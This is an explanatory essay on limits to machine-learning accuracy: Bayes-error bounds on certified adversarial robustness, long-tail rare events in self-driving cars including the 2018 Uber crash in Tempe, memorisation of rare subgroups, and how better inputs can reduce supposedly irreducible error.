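In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) start from the requirement that a robust classifier give all of an input's neighbours the same label as the input. They model this by spreading each input's label evenly over the points within the permitted distance, which blurs each class's distribution, an operation called convolution. Their first theorem is that training for robustness fits a classifier to the blurred distribution instead of the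 original one.

Its second theorem is that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. At any point, the blurred distribution averages what the original held nearby. The best classifier for the original could choose a different class at each of those nearby points, but the best classifier for the blurred version must choose one class for the whole average. In symbols, with p<sub>k</sub> for the distribution of class k and v for the blur,

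max<sub>k</sub> (p<sub>k</sub> ∗ v) ≤ (max<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>) ∗ v

Blurring by 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. On Chan, another artificial data set, the error rose more, from 5.39% to 9.66%, because the classes alternate over short distances.

However, blurring alone underestimates how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust. In the two-signal example, random shifts of up to 0.5 give a Bayes error of only 16.8%, because a random shift is as likely to help as to hurt. Zhang and Sun therefore also find the boundary between the classes in the blurred distribution. They count every input within the permitted distance of that boundary as an error, then add the ordinary errors among the remaining inputs.

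### The doubling result and the definition behind it

The same paper has a corollary that is simple enough to quote without its conditions. For K classes,

irreducible robustness error ≥ K/(K − 1) × Bayes error

With two classes the factor is 2, and with ten it is about 1.11.

To prove the corollary, we call an input doubtful if it has more than one possible label. The most likely of K labels has a probability of at least 1/K, so the best classifier is wrong on a doubtful input with probability at most (K − 1)/K. The Bayes error is therefore at most (K − 1)/K times the share of doubtful inputs. If every doubtful input counts as a robustness failure, rearranging this bound gives the corollary.

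The "if" in that last step is a strong condition. It follows from a strict definition of robustness, under which a classifier is robust at an input only if its answer matches every label that could occur there or nearby. Under this definition, no model can be robust at an input with a 99% chance of being a horse, because another label could also occur there.

Patterns A and B from the worked example at the start have a Bayes error of 12%. Both patterns are doubtful, so the strict robustness error is 100%, and the corollary's lower bound is 24%, twice the Bayes error. Under the ordinary definition, which requires a correct answer that stays the same nearby, the minimum error depends on the distance between the patterns. If they are far apart, the minimum stays at 12%. If they are close together, the best robust classifier answers "yes" to everything and is wrong 16% of the time, which is still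 well below 24%.

Zhang and Sun's own results also differ between the two definitions. Under the ordinary definition, their error floor for Moons is 14.28%, less than twice the Bayes error of 8.54%. When they scored the trained Moons classifier by the strict definition, its robust accuracy fell from 84.24% to practically zero. They suggest that such drops may be a reason to rethink the strict requirement, which seems right. The doubling theorem is valid, but it applies to a requirement that few users would have.

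### The computed bounds and what models have reached

The bounds that matter in practice use the ordinary definition. Researchers compare them with certified accuracy, the share of test cases where a model is right and a verification program proves that no permitted change alters its answer. Zhang and Sun put the highest possible certified accuracy for Moons at 85.72%, and the classifier they trained reached 84.24%. For FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), they put the limit at about 75% and reached 73.78%. For CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as horse and ship), they put the limit at 67.49% and reached 60.12%. The permitted change for CIFAR-10 was 2/255, or two steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value.

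Certified accuracy has risen since then but has not passed the bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" trained on adversarial examples, while also making the student easy to verify. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. "Under attack" is the share of images still classified correctly after a standard set of attacks.

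| Model | Permitted change | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, student (mean of six runs) | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| Melis and colleagues, student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Melis and colleagues, teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues, student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The best certified figure at 2/255 is only 2.4 points below the bound of 67.49%, but the teacher's results suggest that something other than the bound may keep it low. The teacher resisted attacks on 72.41% of images, yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within its time limit. The time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so certified accuracy may be low because proofs are hard to find, even where the classifier is robust.

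Accuracy under attack has the opposite weakness, since a stronger attack might succeed where the standard ones failed, so the 72.41% does not prove the bound wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) shows a much larger gap. Its best model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images under attack with changes of up to 8/255. Any change of 2/255 also falls within 8/255, so a model that is robust at the larger distance is robust at the smaller one. If 67.49% were the ceiling at 2/255, the attacks must have missed a successful change for at least six images in every hundred, even though they could make changes four times as large.

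An older method may already have reached the bound with a proof. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used classifiers that take a vote over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added. They certified 81% of CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes across the image. Shifting all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives a distance of about 0.43. Linear interpolation between the two results gives a certified accuracy of roughly 68% at that distance, right at the supposed limit. The interpolation is crude, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

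The 67.49% ceiling is doubtful for two reasons. First, nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small smooth bump around each known image. With 3,072 dimensions and only tens of thousands of images, this estimate is very rough, and the bumps can make classes overlap. Second, the formula appears slightly too pessimistic. For the two-signal example with shifts of up to 0.5, it gives a minimum error of 31.6%, but a simple cut-off at zero achieves 30.9%. The formula blurs the inputs and then also discards a margin, so it counts part of the same shift twice.

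Large enough changes to the input defeat any useful classifier. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests of a small network on CIFAR-10 under increasingly large changes to the images. With one training method, accuracy under attack was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a classifier would score under any attack by giving every image the same label.

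### Whether natural images fit the argument

Requiring robustness raises the minimum error only if inputs with different correct answers lie close together. Patrone and Kearsley note that an error-free classifier is possible if the classes do not overlap. For that classifier to be robust as well, the gap between classes must be wider than twice the permitted change. It can then give each point the label of the nearest genuine input. A permitted change leaves an input closer to its original position than to any input in another class, so the label stays correct.

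People can usually easily tell a horse from a ship, which suggests that most natural images are far from the boundary. Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that real data sets may be well separated. They reply that cameras and compression always lose some information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images. They also show a photograph of an animal from behind that looks like a cat but could be a dog.

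The reply establishes that some ambiguity exists, but the argument needs much more. A picture labelled by fifty people counts towards the ambiguous third even if only one of them disagrees by clicking the wrong button. Zhang and Sun use Bayes errors of only 3.1% to 5.2% for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, while their robustness floors are at least six times higher. Nearly all of the claimed limit therefore comes from clear images that supposedly lie near an image of another class, and disagreement among annotators is not evidence that they do.

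Bartoldson and colleagues tested the point more directly by showing people the altered images that had fooled their best model. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. In one case, people no longer saw the horse named in the label. So changes of up to 8/255 can move some natural images into another class, and a model that still outputs "horse" is arguably wrong. They also extrapolate from many training runs to predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre chips of the time.

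A ceiling near 90% at 8/255 is incompatible with one of 67.49% at 2/255. Both are estimates, but the 90% figure seems more believable because human judgements and the trend across models both support it. If it is right, most of the current robustness error on CIFAR-10 is learning error that would take vast resources to remove.

Robust training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images in most tests. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10, models trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images. When the limit was instead a straight-line distance of 0.5 between the original and altered images, some robust models matched or beat the ordinary reference model, so the loss depends on which changes a model must withstand.

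### Random noise costs less than an attacker

Sensor noise, such as that from a dirty lens, is not deliberate, so how often a nearby input changes the answer is more relevant than whether one ever could. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, allow a share κ of an input's neighbours to get a different answer. They prove that the best classifier then gives each input the most common answer among its neighbours, and that the highest possible accuracy lies between the limit for certified accuracy and the limit for ordinary accuracy.

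Allowing even a few exceptions makes a large difference for images. At the optimum, an input that passes this weaker test is fully robust only within a smaller distance, which for n input values and a permitted change ε is

ε × (1 − (2κ)<sup>1/n</sup>)

With κ = 0.1 and two input values, that is 55% of the original distance. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about one part in 1,900. The requirement of complete robustness then almost disappears, and the limit rises nearly to the limit for ordinary accuracy.

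The experimental results are consistent with the calculation. At 2/255 and κ = 0.1, a training method designed for this goal reached 90.63% on CIFAR-10, and 90.77% with a vote over 100 random neighbours, which is within about 0.2 points of the calculated limit. Voting helped a less specialised model much more, raising its accuracy from 76.07% to 81.38%. The calculated limit again relies on estimated probabilities, but the measured accuracies do not. They are about 25 points above the certified figures for the same distance.

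### What a drop under sensor corruption means

Changes of 2/255 are tiny compared with the noise in a real sensor. A mid-grey pixel that collects 100 photons has noise of about 13 steps on the 255-step scale, so a certificate for two steps offers no protection at night. Corruption benchmarks test larger disturbances, typically by adding simulated noise, blur, fog or rain to ordinary test images at several strengths and recording a model's accuracy at each. Simulation makes the tests repeatable, but it can miss features of real bad weather, such as a raindrop that stays on the lens for a hundred frames.

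The drop in accuracy combines the effects of lost information and a model's lack of preparation for the changed input. Suppose the sensor in the two-signal example deteriorates and its noise doubles. The error rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, and retraining cannot reduce it, because a cut-off at zero is still the best rule. Suppose instead that the noise stays the same but glare adds 1 to every reading. The old cut-off then gets half of the −1 signals wrong, and the overall error is 26.1%. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 brings the error back to 15.9%, because the glare shifted the readings without making the two signals harder to tell apart.

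If a benchmark tests only models trained on clean images, learning error and irreducible error both appear as a loss of accuracy. Testing again after training on corrupted images helps to separate them. Any accuracy recovered had been lost to learning error, while the remaining loss may be irreducible or may need a better model.

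## The view that rare situations never run out

Training on corrupted images helps only with the kinds of corruption that someone thought to include. Some safety engineers argue that training for any open environment has the same limit. In their view, a public road keeps producing situations that no training set contains, so a system keeps failing even though its developers could fix each failure once they had seen it. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a practical data set is finite, while a physical environment usually has an unbounded set of possibilities.

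These failures are learning error, but on this view they continue because nobody ever finishes the training.

### What counts as a corner case

Researchers have no agreed definition of a corner case, but the definitions they use fall into four groups. The first counts any input that makes the model behave wrongly. The second requires relevance, so an unexpected cyclist counts if they are a few metres ahead but not if they are far away. The third requires novelty, meaning that the input differs from the training data, whether or not the model fails on it. The fourth counts the inputs that would improve the model most if it were trained on more of them, and these need not be rare.

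The choice matters for real inputs. Suppose a pedestrian detector mistakes a person in an advertisement on a van for a real pedestrian. The car may brake unnecessarily, which is wrong behaviour, but the input isn't novel if the training data contained many such vans. A three-wheeled motorcycle causes a different problem for a model whose only classes are "motorbike" and "four-wheeler". More pictures of three-wheelers will not help until someone adds a class or decides which existing class is correct.

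One formal definition combines error with relevance. An input x is a corner case if

E[ w(x, Y, c) × loss(f<sub>best</sub>(x), Y) | X = x ] > τ

Here f<sub>best</sub>(x) is the best possible prediction at x, and the loss is the penalty for a wrong answer. The weight w measures how much the case matters, given the input, the true answer and the context c of the task. Developers choose the threshold τ. Suppose a shape is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a post, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. With a weight of 10 for a nearby shape and 0.1 for a distant one, the expected weighted losses are 5 and 0.05. If the threshold is 1, only the nearby shape is a corner case.

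The formula uses the expected loss of the best possible predictor. If the image plainly shows that the person on the van is a picture, the best predictor never gets it wrong, so the expected loss is zero and no weight can raise it above the threshold. The same is true of any rare input with one clear answer. The formula instead selects ambiguous inputs, on which even the best predictor errs and more examples don't help. Yet its purpose in training is to find cases where more data would reduce the error.

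The formula suits that purpose better when it uses a trained model's probabilities in place of the true ones, as it must in practice. But if the model gives a 99% probability that the printed person is real, the expected loss will be low and the mistake will go unnoticed. The formula therefore works only as well as the model's probabilities, which are often unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, defines an edge case more simply as anything missing from the training data or under-represented there, however common it is in the world. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Such clothing is common in rain and at roadworks, but the training data apparently included neither.

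This definition is useful to engineers because it points to a gap that they can fill. Koopman goes further and defines any mistake by a self-driving car as an edge case unless the equipment was faulty. That makes it trivially true that edge cases cause the remaining failures. Koopman's definition would also cover errors from hidden causes, such as a pedestrian's sudden decision to turn round, which no amount of training data would let a car predict.

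### The pedestrian in Tempe

A death during a self-driving test shows how hard it can be to say what was rare about an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, lists the system's changing classifications of her.

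| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
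| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It never correctly predicted her path.

The sensors had supplied enough information to avoid her. At 44 miles per hour, the car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it could have stopped in about 40 metres within the system's own braking limits. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms.

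The Uber crash is a poor example of a situation that nobody could have foreseen. A person crossing a road with a bicycle isn't an exotic event, and the designers could have anticipated it. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the crash could still support the view that even a familiar road eventually produces something new. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture.

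Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. That should help with anything that is hard to classify, such as a wheelchair or a shopping trolley, as well as bicycles. Much of the long-tail argument depends on how often a repair for one case also helps with others.

### Two sets of roads with the same failure rate

Suppose one set of roads has 10,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles. Another set has a million kinds, and each occurs on average once in a billion miles. On either set, a new car meets an average of one surprise per 1,000 miles. Suppose also that developers permanently fix each kind the first time they see it, and that fixing one kind does nothing for any other.

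If a kind of situation occurs at random once every m miles on average, the chance of not having seen it after T miles is e<sup>−T/m</sup>. After 10 million miles, that chance is 37% for the roads with 10,000 kinds and 99% for those with a million. The rate of new surprises falls to the same percentages of its starting value.

| Miles driven | Unseen, of 10,000 kinds | Miles per surprise | Unseen, of a million kinds | Miles per surprise |
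|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 2,700 | 99% | 1,010 |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 22 million | 90% | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | practically none | practically never | 37% | 2,700 |

In the first 10 million miles, developers on the roads with a million kinds of problem fix about 9,950 problems, compared with 6,300 on the other roads. Despite the extra fixes, their car is still almost exactly as unreliable as when they started.

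Counting repeats gives a developer a hint about how many kinds of surprise there are. If nobody fixed anything for 10 million miles, each car would record about 10,000 surprises. On the roads with 10,000 kinds, about 3,700 of those surprises would repeat an earlier kind, compared with about 50 on the roads with a million kinds.

Real surprises presumably vary in frequency. A common model is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most frequent kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With a million kinds in these proportions and the same starting rate of one surprise per 1,000 miles, 63% of the original surprise rate remains after 1 million miles of driving and fixing. After 10 million miles 47% remains, after 100 million 31%, and after a billion 15%. Each tenfold increase in driving removes another 16 percentage points. A developer would see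 quick progress early on and might wrongly expect it to continue.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) applied the same contrast to a car that has one unsafe surprise per million miles and then completes a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers see only 1% of them. Fixing those would improve the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

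*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's introduction to a paper on the subject, therefore warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. The arithmetic is right, but the figure of 100,000 kinds is an assumption used to show what could happen, not a measurement of how many exist.

In his 2026 essay, Koopman gives a reason to expect many surprises, which is that familiar things can combine in ways that change what a driver should do. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if a road worker is holding up the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes stop signs, poles and people, but a model will not learn the difference from that alone.

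Counting combinations of ordinary things greatly exaggerates the number of surprises a driver can meet. A list of 1,000 things yields about 166 million different trios, but most of them make no difference to a driver. If a model can already deal with a pigeon, a bakery and a parked van separately, it does not need a training example that contains all three.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

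In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that seeing a problem once is enough to fix it. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when they are in the data.

They distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed often grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neural networks often cope with many variables by finding simpler patterns in complicated data. But their training relies on averages, in which rare events are easily lost.

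For each training example, a program calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve the result on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the average direction. Liu and Feng assume that only a share ρ of the examples are safety-critical. The gradients from ordinary driving average to zero because they carry no information about safety, but they still vary at random.

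Let X be the gradient from one example, taken for a single parameter, and let μ be its average. With n examples, the variance of the estimated gradient is

(E[X²] − μ²) / n

Now replace every ordinary example's gradient with zero. The average is still μ. If critical and ordinary gradients are about equally large, only a share ρ of E[X²] remains, and the variance falls to

(ρE[X²] − μ²) / n

If a fraction ρ of the examples is critical, including the gradients from ordinary examples makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large. When one example in a million is critical, a developer who includes the ordinary gradients needs at least a million times as many examples for an equally precise estimate.

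That factor depends heavily on assuming that ordinary gradients stay as large as critical ones. Liu and Feng say this is most plausible at the start of training. Once a model has mastered ordinary driving, those gradients usually shrink, and if they shrank to zero, the two variances would be equal. The curse is real, but for a well-trained model the factor is probably much smaller than a million.

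Training only on critical events is difficult because someone has to find them first. Crashes alone are not enough, because a model also needs near misses to learn which actions prevent a crash. Even in a recording of a crash, much of the drive may be uneventful. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024), Bai, Yang and colleagues, including Feng, propose training in several stages, each with a higher concentration of critical events than the last. They want a model that neither fails to predict danger nor raises constant false alarms.

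### Learning a subgroup from one example

Other tasks besides driving have a long tail. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a good learner has to fit every oddity in its training data. Feldman sets out to explain why image classifiers often get nearly every training image right, including mislabelled ones, while doing much worse on new images. Classical theory treats this as a fault, because a model that fits every oddity may have missed the general pattern.

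In his model, each class is a mixture of subgroups. "Bird" might include owls in flight and ducklings seen from above. Some subgroups are so rare that a training set of n examples contains only one example of each. If a subgroup's true frequency is around 1/n, learning that example is worthwhile because more such cases will come up. If the subgroup is far rarer, learning it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subgroup it has seen, so the best policy is to memorise all such examples rather than miss the useful ones.

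Feldman defines memorisation by a comparison. Train the model many times with an example and many times without it. The degree of memorisation is

P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

A high value means that the rest of the data did not teach the model the answer.

His numerical example has 50,000 subgroups in Zipf proportions and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable rate is about 15%.

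Every subgroup in this model has a single correct label, so the Bayes error is zero. The best learner is still wrong 15% of the time, because about 17% of new cases come from subgroups it has never seen, and it guesses only a tenth of those correctly. Feldman's example shows that even an ideal learner can make many mistakes on a problem with no irreducible error, though he did not set out to show that rare situations never run out.

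As evidence that memorisation helps, he cites image classifiers trained with a privacy method that prevents them from memorising individual examples. Their accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7%, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without the method. Such methods also add random noise during training, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, looked for a long tail of features in real classifiers. They trained 20 networks on random sets of 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, and identified 680 features that the networks had learned. A few features were common and the rest were rare. Fewer networks had learned the rarer ones, and the images that were hardest for the networks to classify tended to have many rare features. This supports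 Feldman's picture of the data, although the features depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose. Because CIFAR-10 is a fixed collection, the study also can't show that the tail goes on for ever.

Feldman's conclusion depends on assuming that many subgroups have answers that a model cannot work out from other subgroups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this line of work, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical data sets.

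### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that there are very many kinds of surprise and that learning to handle one kind helps little with the others. If lessons carry over widely, the large number of kinds stops mattering. Suppose the million kinds in the earlier example formed 1,000 groups of 1,000, and fixing one kind also fixed the rest of its group. After 10 million miles, the car would meet one surprise per 22 million miles instead of one per 1,010. The groups must be large for this to work, because with groups of ten the car would still meet one surprise per 1,100 miles.

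Evidence is mixed on how much learning from some rare cases helps with others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's work and argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle combinations it has not seen. A model that had memorised one child in a dinosaur costume and one adult on a unicycle might then cope with a person in a dinosaur costume riding a unicycle. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes a more deliberate approach, in which the developer's software groups rare failures by a suspected shared weakness, searches for similar examples to test the suspicion, and then selects training data for the whole group. This is a company's description of its own product, but the approach is the right one to try if the tail consists of large groups of related failures.

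Koopman points out that retraining may fail to fix even the problem it targets. He cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behaviour is harder to correct when a system is trained as a single network, from sensors to steering.

Developers can also look for surprises before they happen, which the comparison of the two sets of roads leaves out. In *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), Waymo acknowledged that even a million miles of testing would not show everything, and described a team that invented strange situations and staged them on a test track. The company has since automated much of the search. Waymo (2026) describes a program that looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Simulation can make a known danger a thousand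 times more common, but it helps less with a danger that neither its designers nor its data suggest. Koopman expects training data from generative AI to help with some unusual combinations, but not to solve the problem.

Statistics may also help estimate rare behaviour before anyone has seen much of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a formula with only one or two parameters describes the random variation in human and automated driving, including its rare extremes. Such a formula could make simulated crashes occur at realistic rates, but it would not list the unfamiliar objects and situations that a car might meet.

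New vehicles, signs and customs keep appearing on the roads, which strengthens the case that rare situations never run out. Suppose 100 new kinds of situation appear every year, and each causes one failure somewhere in a fleet before developers fix it for every car. The fleet will have about 100 such failures a year for as long as it operates. But that is one failure per million miles if the fleet drives 100 million miles a year, and one per 100 million miles if it drives 10 billion. Failures can therefore continue forever while becoming rarer for each passenger as the fleet drives more.

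Whether that is good enough depends on the task. In the forum discussion *What's hard about long tails*, one participant objects that large technology companies make very useful software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. Another replies that this works because such software does not need to be highly reliable. Driverless cars do need to be, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety problems developers must handle. Human drivers average roughly 100 million miles per fatal crash. If a driverless car met one surprise per 1,000 miles and one in 10,000 surprises killed someone, it would cause a death every 10 million miles, about ten times the human rate.

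## The view that most of this error can be removed

Developers remove learning error when they fix a rare failure. Some researchers think people can also remove much of the error caused by noise and hidden causes, by changing the inputs a model receives. Irreducible error is always defined for a particular set of inputs. On this view, "irreducible" describes what people happened to measure and how well, rather than a permanent feature of the world.

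The history of measurement supports this view. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work. Until recently, collecting such data was impractical, so anything about a person's life that only the marks could have predicted would have counted as irreducible error, even though the marks existed. Yan and Rahal also worry that if error is called irreducible, officials may conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable and give up on predictions that could one day help them prevent harm.

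### Four parts of a wrong prediction

Yan and Rahal divide the gap between a prediction and the truth into four parts. In their notation, y<sub>true</sub> is the outcome as a perfect measurement would record it, and y<sub>obs</sub> is the outcome in the data. Likewise, x<sub>true</sub> is an ideal set of inputs, with nothing relevant missing and every value correct, and x<sub>obs</sub> is the set that researchers have. The function f* is the true relationship between the ideal inputs and the outcome, and f(x | y) is the prediction at x of a model trained on outcomes y. Then

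y<sub>true</sub> = [f*(x<sub>true</sub>) − f(x<sub>true</sub> | y<sub>true</sub>)] + [f(x<sub>true</sub> | y<sub>true</sub>) − f(x<sub>true</sub> | y<sub>obs</sub>)] + [f(x<sub>true</sub> | y<sub>obs</sub>) − f(x<sub>obs</sub> | y<sub>obs</sub>)] + f(x<sub>obs</sub> | y<sub>obs</sub>) + ε

where f(x<sub>obs</sub> | y<sub>obs</sub>) is today's prediction and ε is pure chance. Every model prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave f*(x<sub>true</sub>) + ε. The equation is therefore true by definition, and the useful part is what the brackets stand for.

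Suppose a model predicts a grade of 3.1 for a girl who goes on to average 2.5. The table starts with today's prediction and shows the result of correcting one flaw at a time.

| Prediction | Grade | Part of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model and data | 3.1 | |
| With ideal inputs | 2.9 | Measurement of the inputs |
| Also trained on correct outcomes | 2.7 | Measurement of the outcome |
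| Also with the true relationship | 2.6 | Model approximation |
| Her actual grade | 2.5 | Pure chance (nobody can remove it) |

Part of the error comes from how the inputs are measured. They can omit causes, such as a helpful neighbour whom no survey asked about, and they can contain noise and coarse answers. Lundberg and colleagues would call most of this part of the error irreducible.

How the outcome is measured matters because the model learned from flawed records of other children's grades. A record can also be accurate but a poor measure of what people care about. For example, Charles's one term of online school in the basement was arguably a poor measure of how he did at school, since he says he got As in every later year. This bracket covers only the harm that bad records do in training. If the records used for scoring are wrong too, even a perfect prediction will look wrong.

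Model approximation is the error a model makes, even with ideal data, because it differs from the true relationship. This can happen when the model is too simple or had too few examples.

In this invented case, five sixths of the gap could in principle be removed. In real cases, the parts can have opposite signs, so correcting one flaw may make a particular prediction worse. Their sizes also depend on the order of the corrections, since better inputs may help a good model more than a bad one. Nobody can calculate the parts for a real child, because nobody has the ideal inputs or knows the true relationship. The scheme can therefore help identify where improvements might come from, but not how large they would be.

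### How close predictions are to the limit

Yan and Rahal claim that nobody can know how close current predictions are to the limit. To measure ε, researchers would first have to remove every other error, and they could not tell when they had finished. A model whose accuracy has stopped improving may have reached the limit, or it may lack an input that nobody has thought of. Researchers also cannot foresee what data people will be able to collect or how powerful learning methods will become.

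This argument seems right, but if nobody knows where the limit is, nobody knows that most of the error can be removed. Yan and Rahal largely accept this. They write that chance may play a large part, that some data may be impossible to collect and that some outcomes may be truly random. They expect text prediction and machine translation to come closer to perfection than predictions of human behaviour. The wording of a question also matters, because predicting whether someone will have a child is a different task from predicting when.

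They also expect chance to matter more for distant outcomes. A person's vote is easier to predict at the next election than two elections after that. This fits their definition only if random events keep accumulating in between, because in a fully deterministic world, someone with ideal inputs could predict both votes perfectly.

As evidence that accuracy is rising, Yan and Rahal cite Savcisens and colleagues (2024), who used administrative records, and Wolfram and colleagues (2022), who used essays that children had written about their lives. Yan and Rahal write that such approaches are beginning to allow high accuracy, but they give no figures, so the claim can't be compared with the best score of 0.19 for school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge.

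A fair comparison would need the same outcome, a similar population and the same score. Accuracy alone can be very misleading. If 5% of a group die within some period, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate, but it would get about −0.05 on the Challenge's score, slightly worse than predicting the average risk for everyone. Administrative records also tend to cover far more people than a survey, so a better result could come from more examples rather than better inputs. To separate these effects, Yan and Rahal recommend changing the inputs within a single prediction task and recording how quickly each kind of error falls.

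### What more examples and more measurements do

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between these improvements. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting the confidence of groups of classifiers, describes what each should do on average.

| Change | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Falls | No effect |
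| Better assumptions built into the model | Falls | No effect |
| More features for each case | Usually rises | Falls or stays the same |
| Less noise | Falls | Falls strongly |

More examples therefore reduce learning error, while measuring more factors reduces the error that would remain even with unlimited examples. Heiss and colleagues give the example of using only a house's price and size to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and size have different outcomes. Adding the location would explain much of this difference, which even a million more sales without locations would leave unexplained.

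New features can increase epistemic uncertainty because they divide the examples into smaller groups. In pattern B from the earlier example, 40% of cases are "yes". If a model has seen 20 cases of this pattern, its estimate of that 40% has an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 / 20 = 0.012. Adding a useless yes/no feature that splits the cases evenly leaves ten examples in each half. If the model estimates each half separately, the average squared error doubles to 0.024.

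A feature that determines the answer helps much more, because it removes the whole aleatoric variance of 0.24 in pattern B and a model can learn to use it from a handful of cases. Yan and Rahal expect predictions to improve, perhaps in jumps, as relevant information accumulates. With a fixed number of examples, this improvement depends on whether each new feature removes more error than learning it adds.

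The effects in the table are averages, and a new feature can make some cases harder to predict. A 1,000-square-foot flat priced at $10 million looks almost certain not to sell. If a new feature identifies it as a penthouse on Park Avenue in New York, the odds of a sale may be closer to even.

Heiss and colleagues want developers to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty before paying for more data. They train several classifiers on the same task and compare the answers. If every classifier gives even odds, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, as when several doctors all say they can't tell what is wrong. If the classifiers give confident but conflicting answers, it looks epistemic, as when doctors give conflicting diagnoses.

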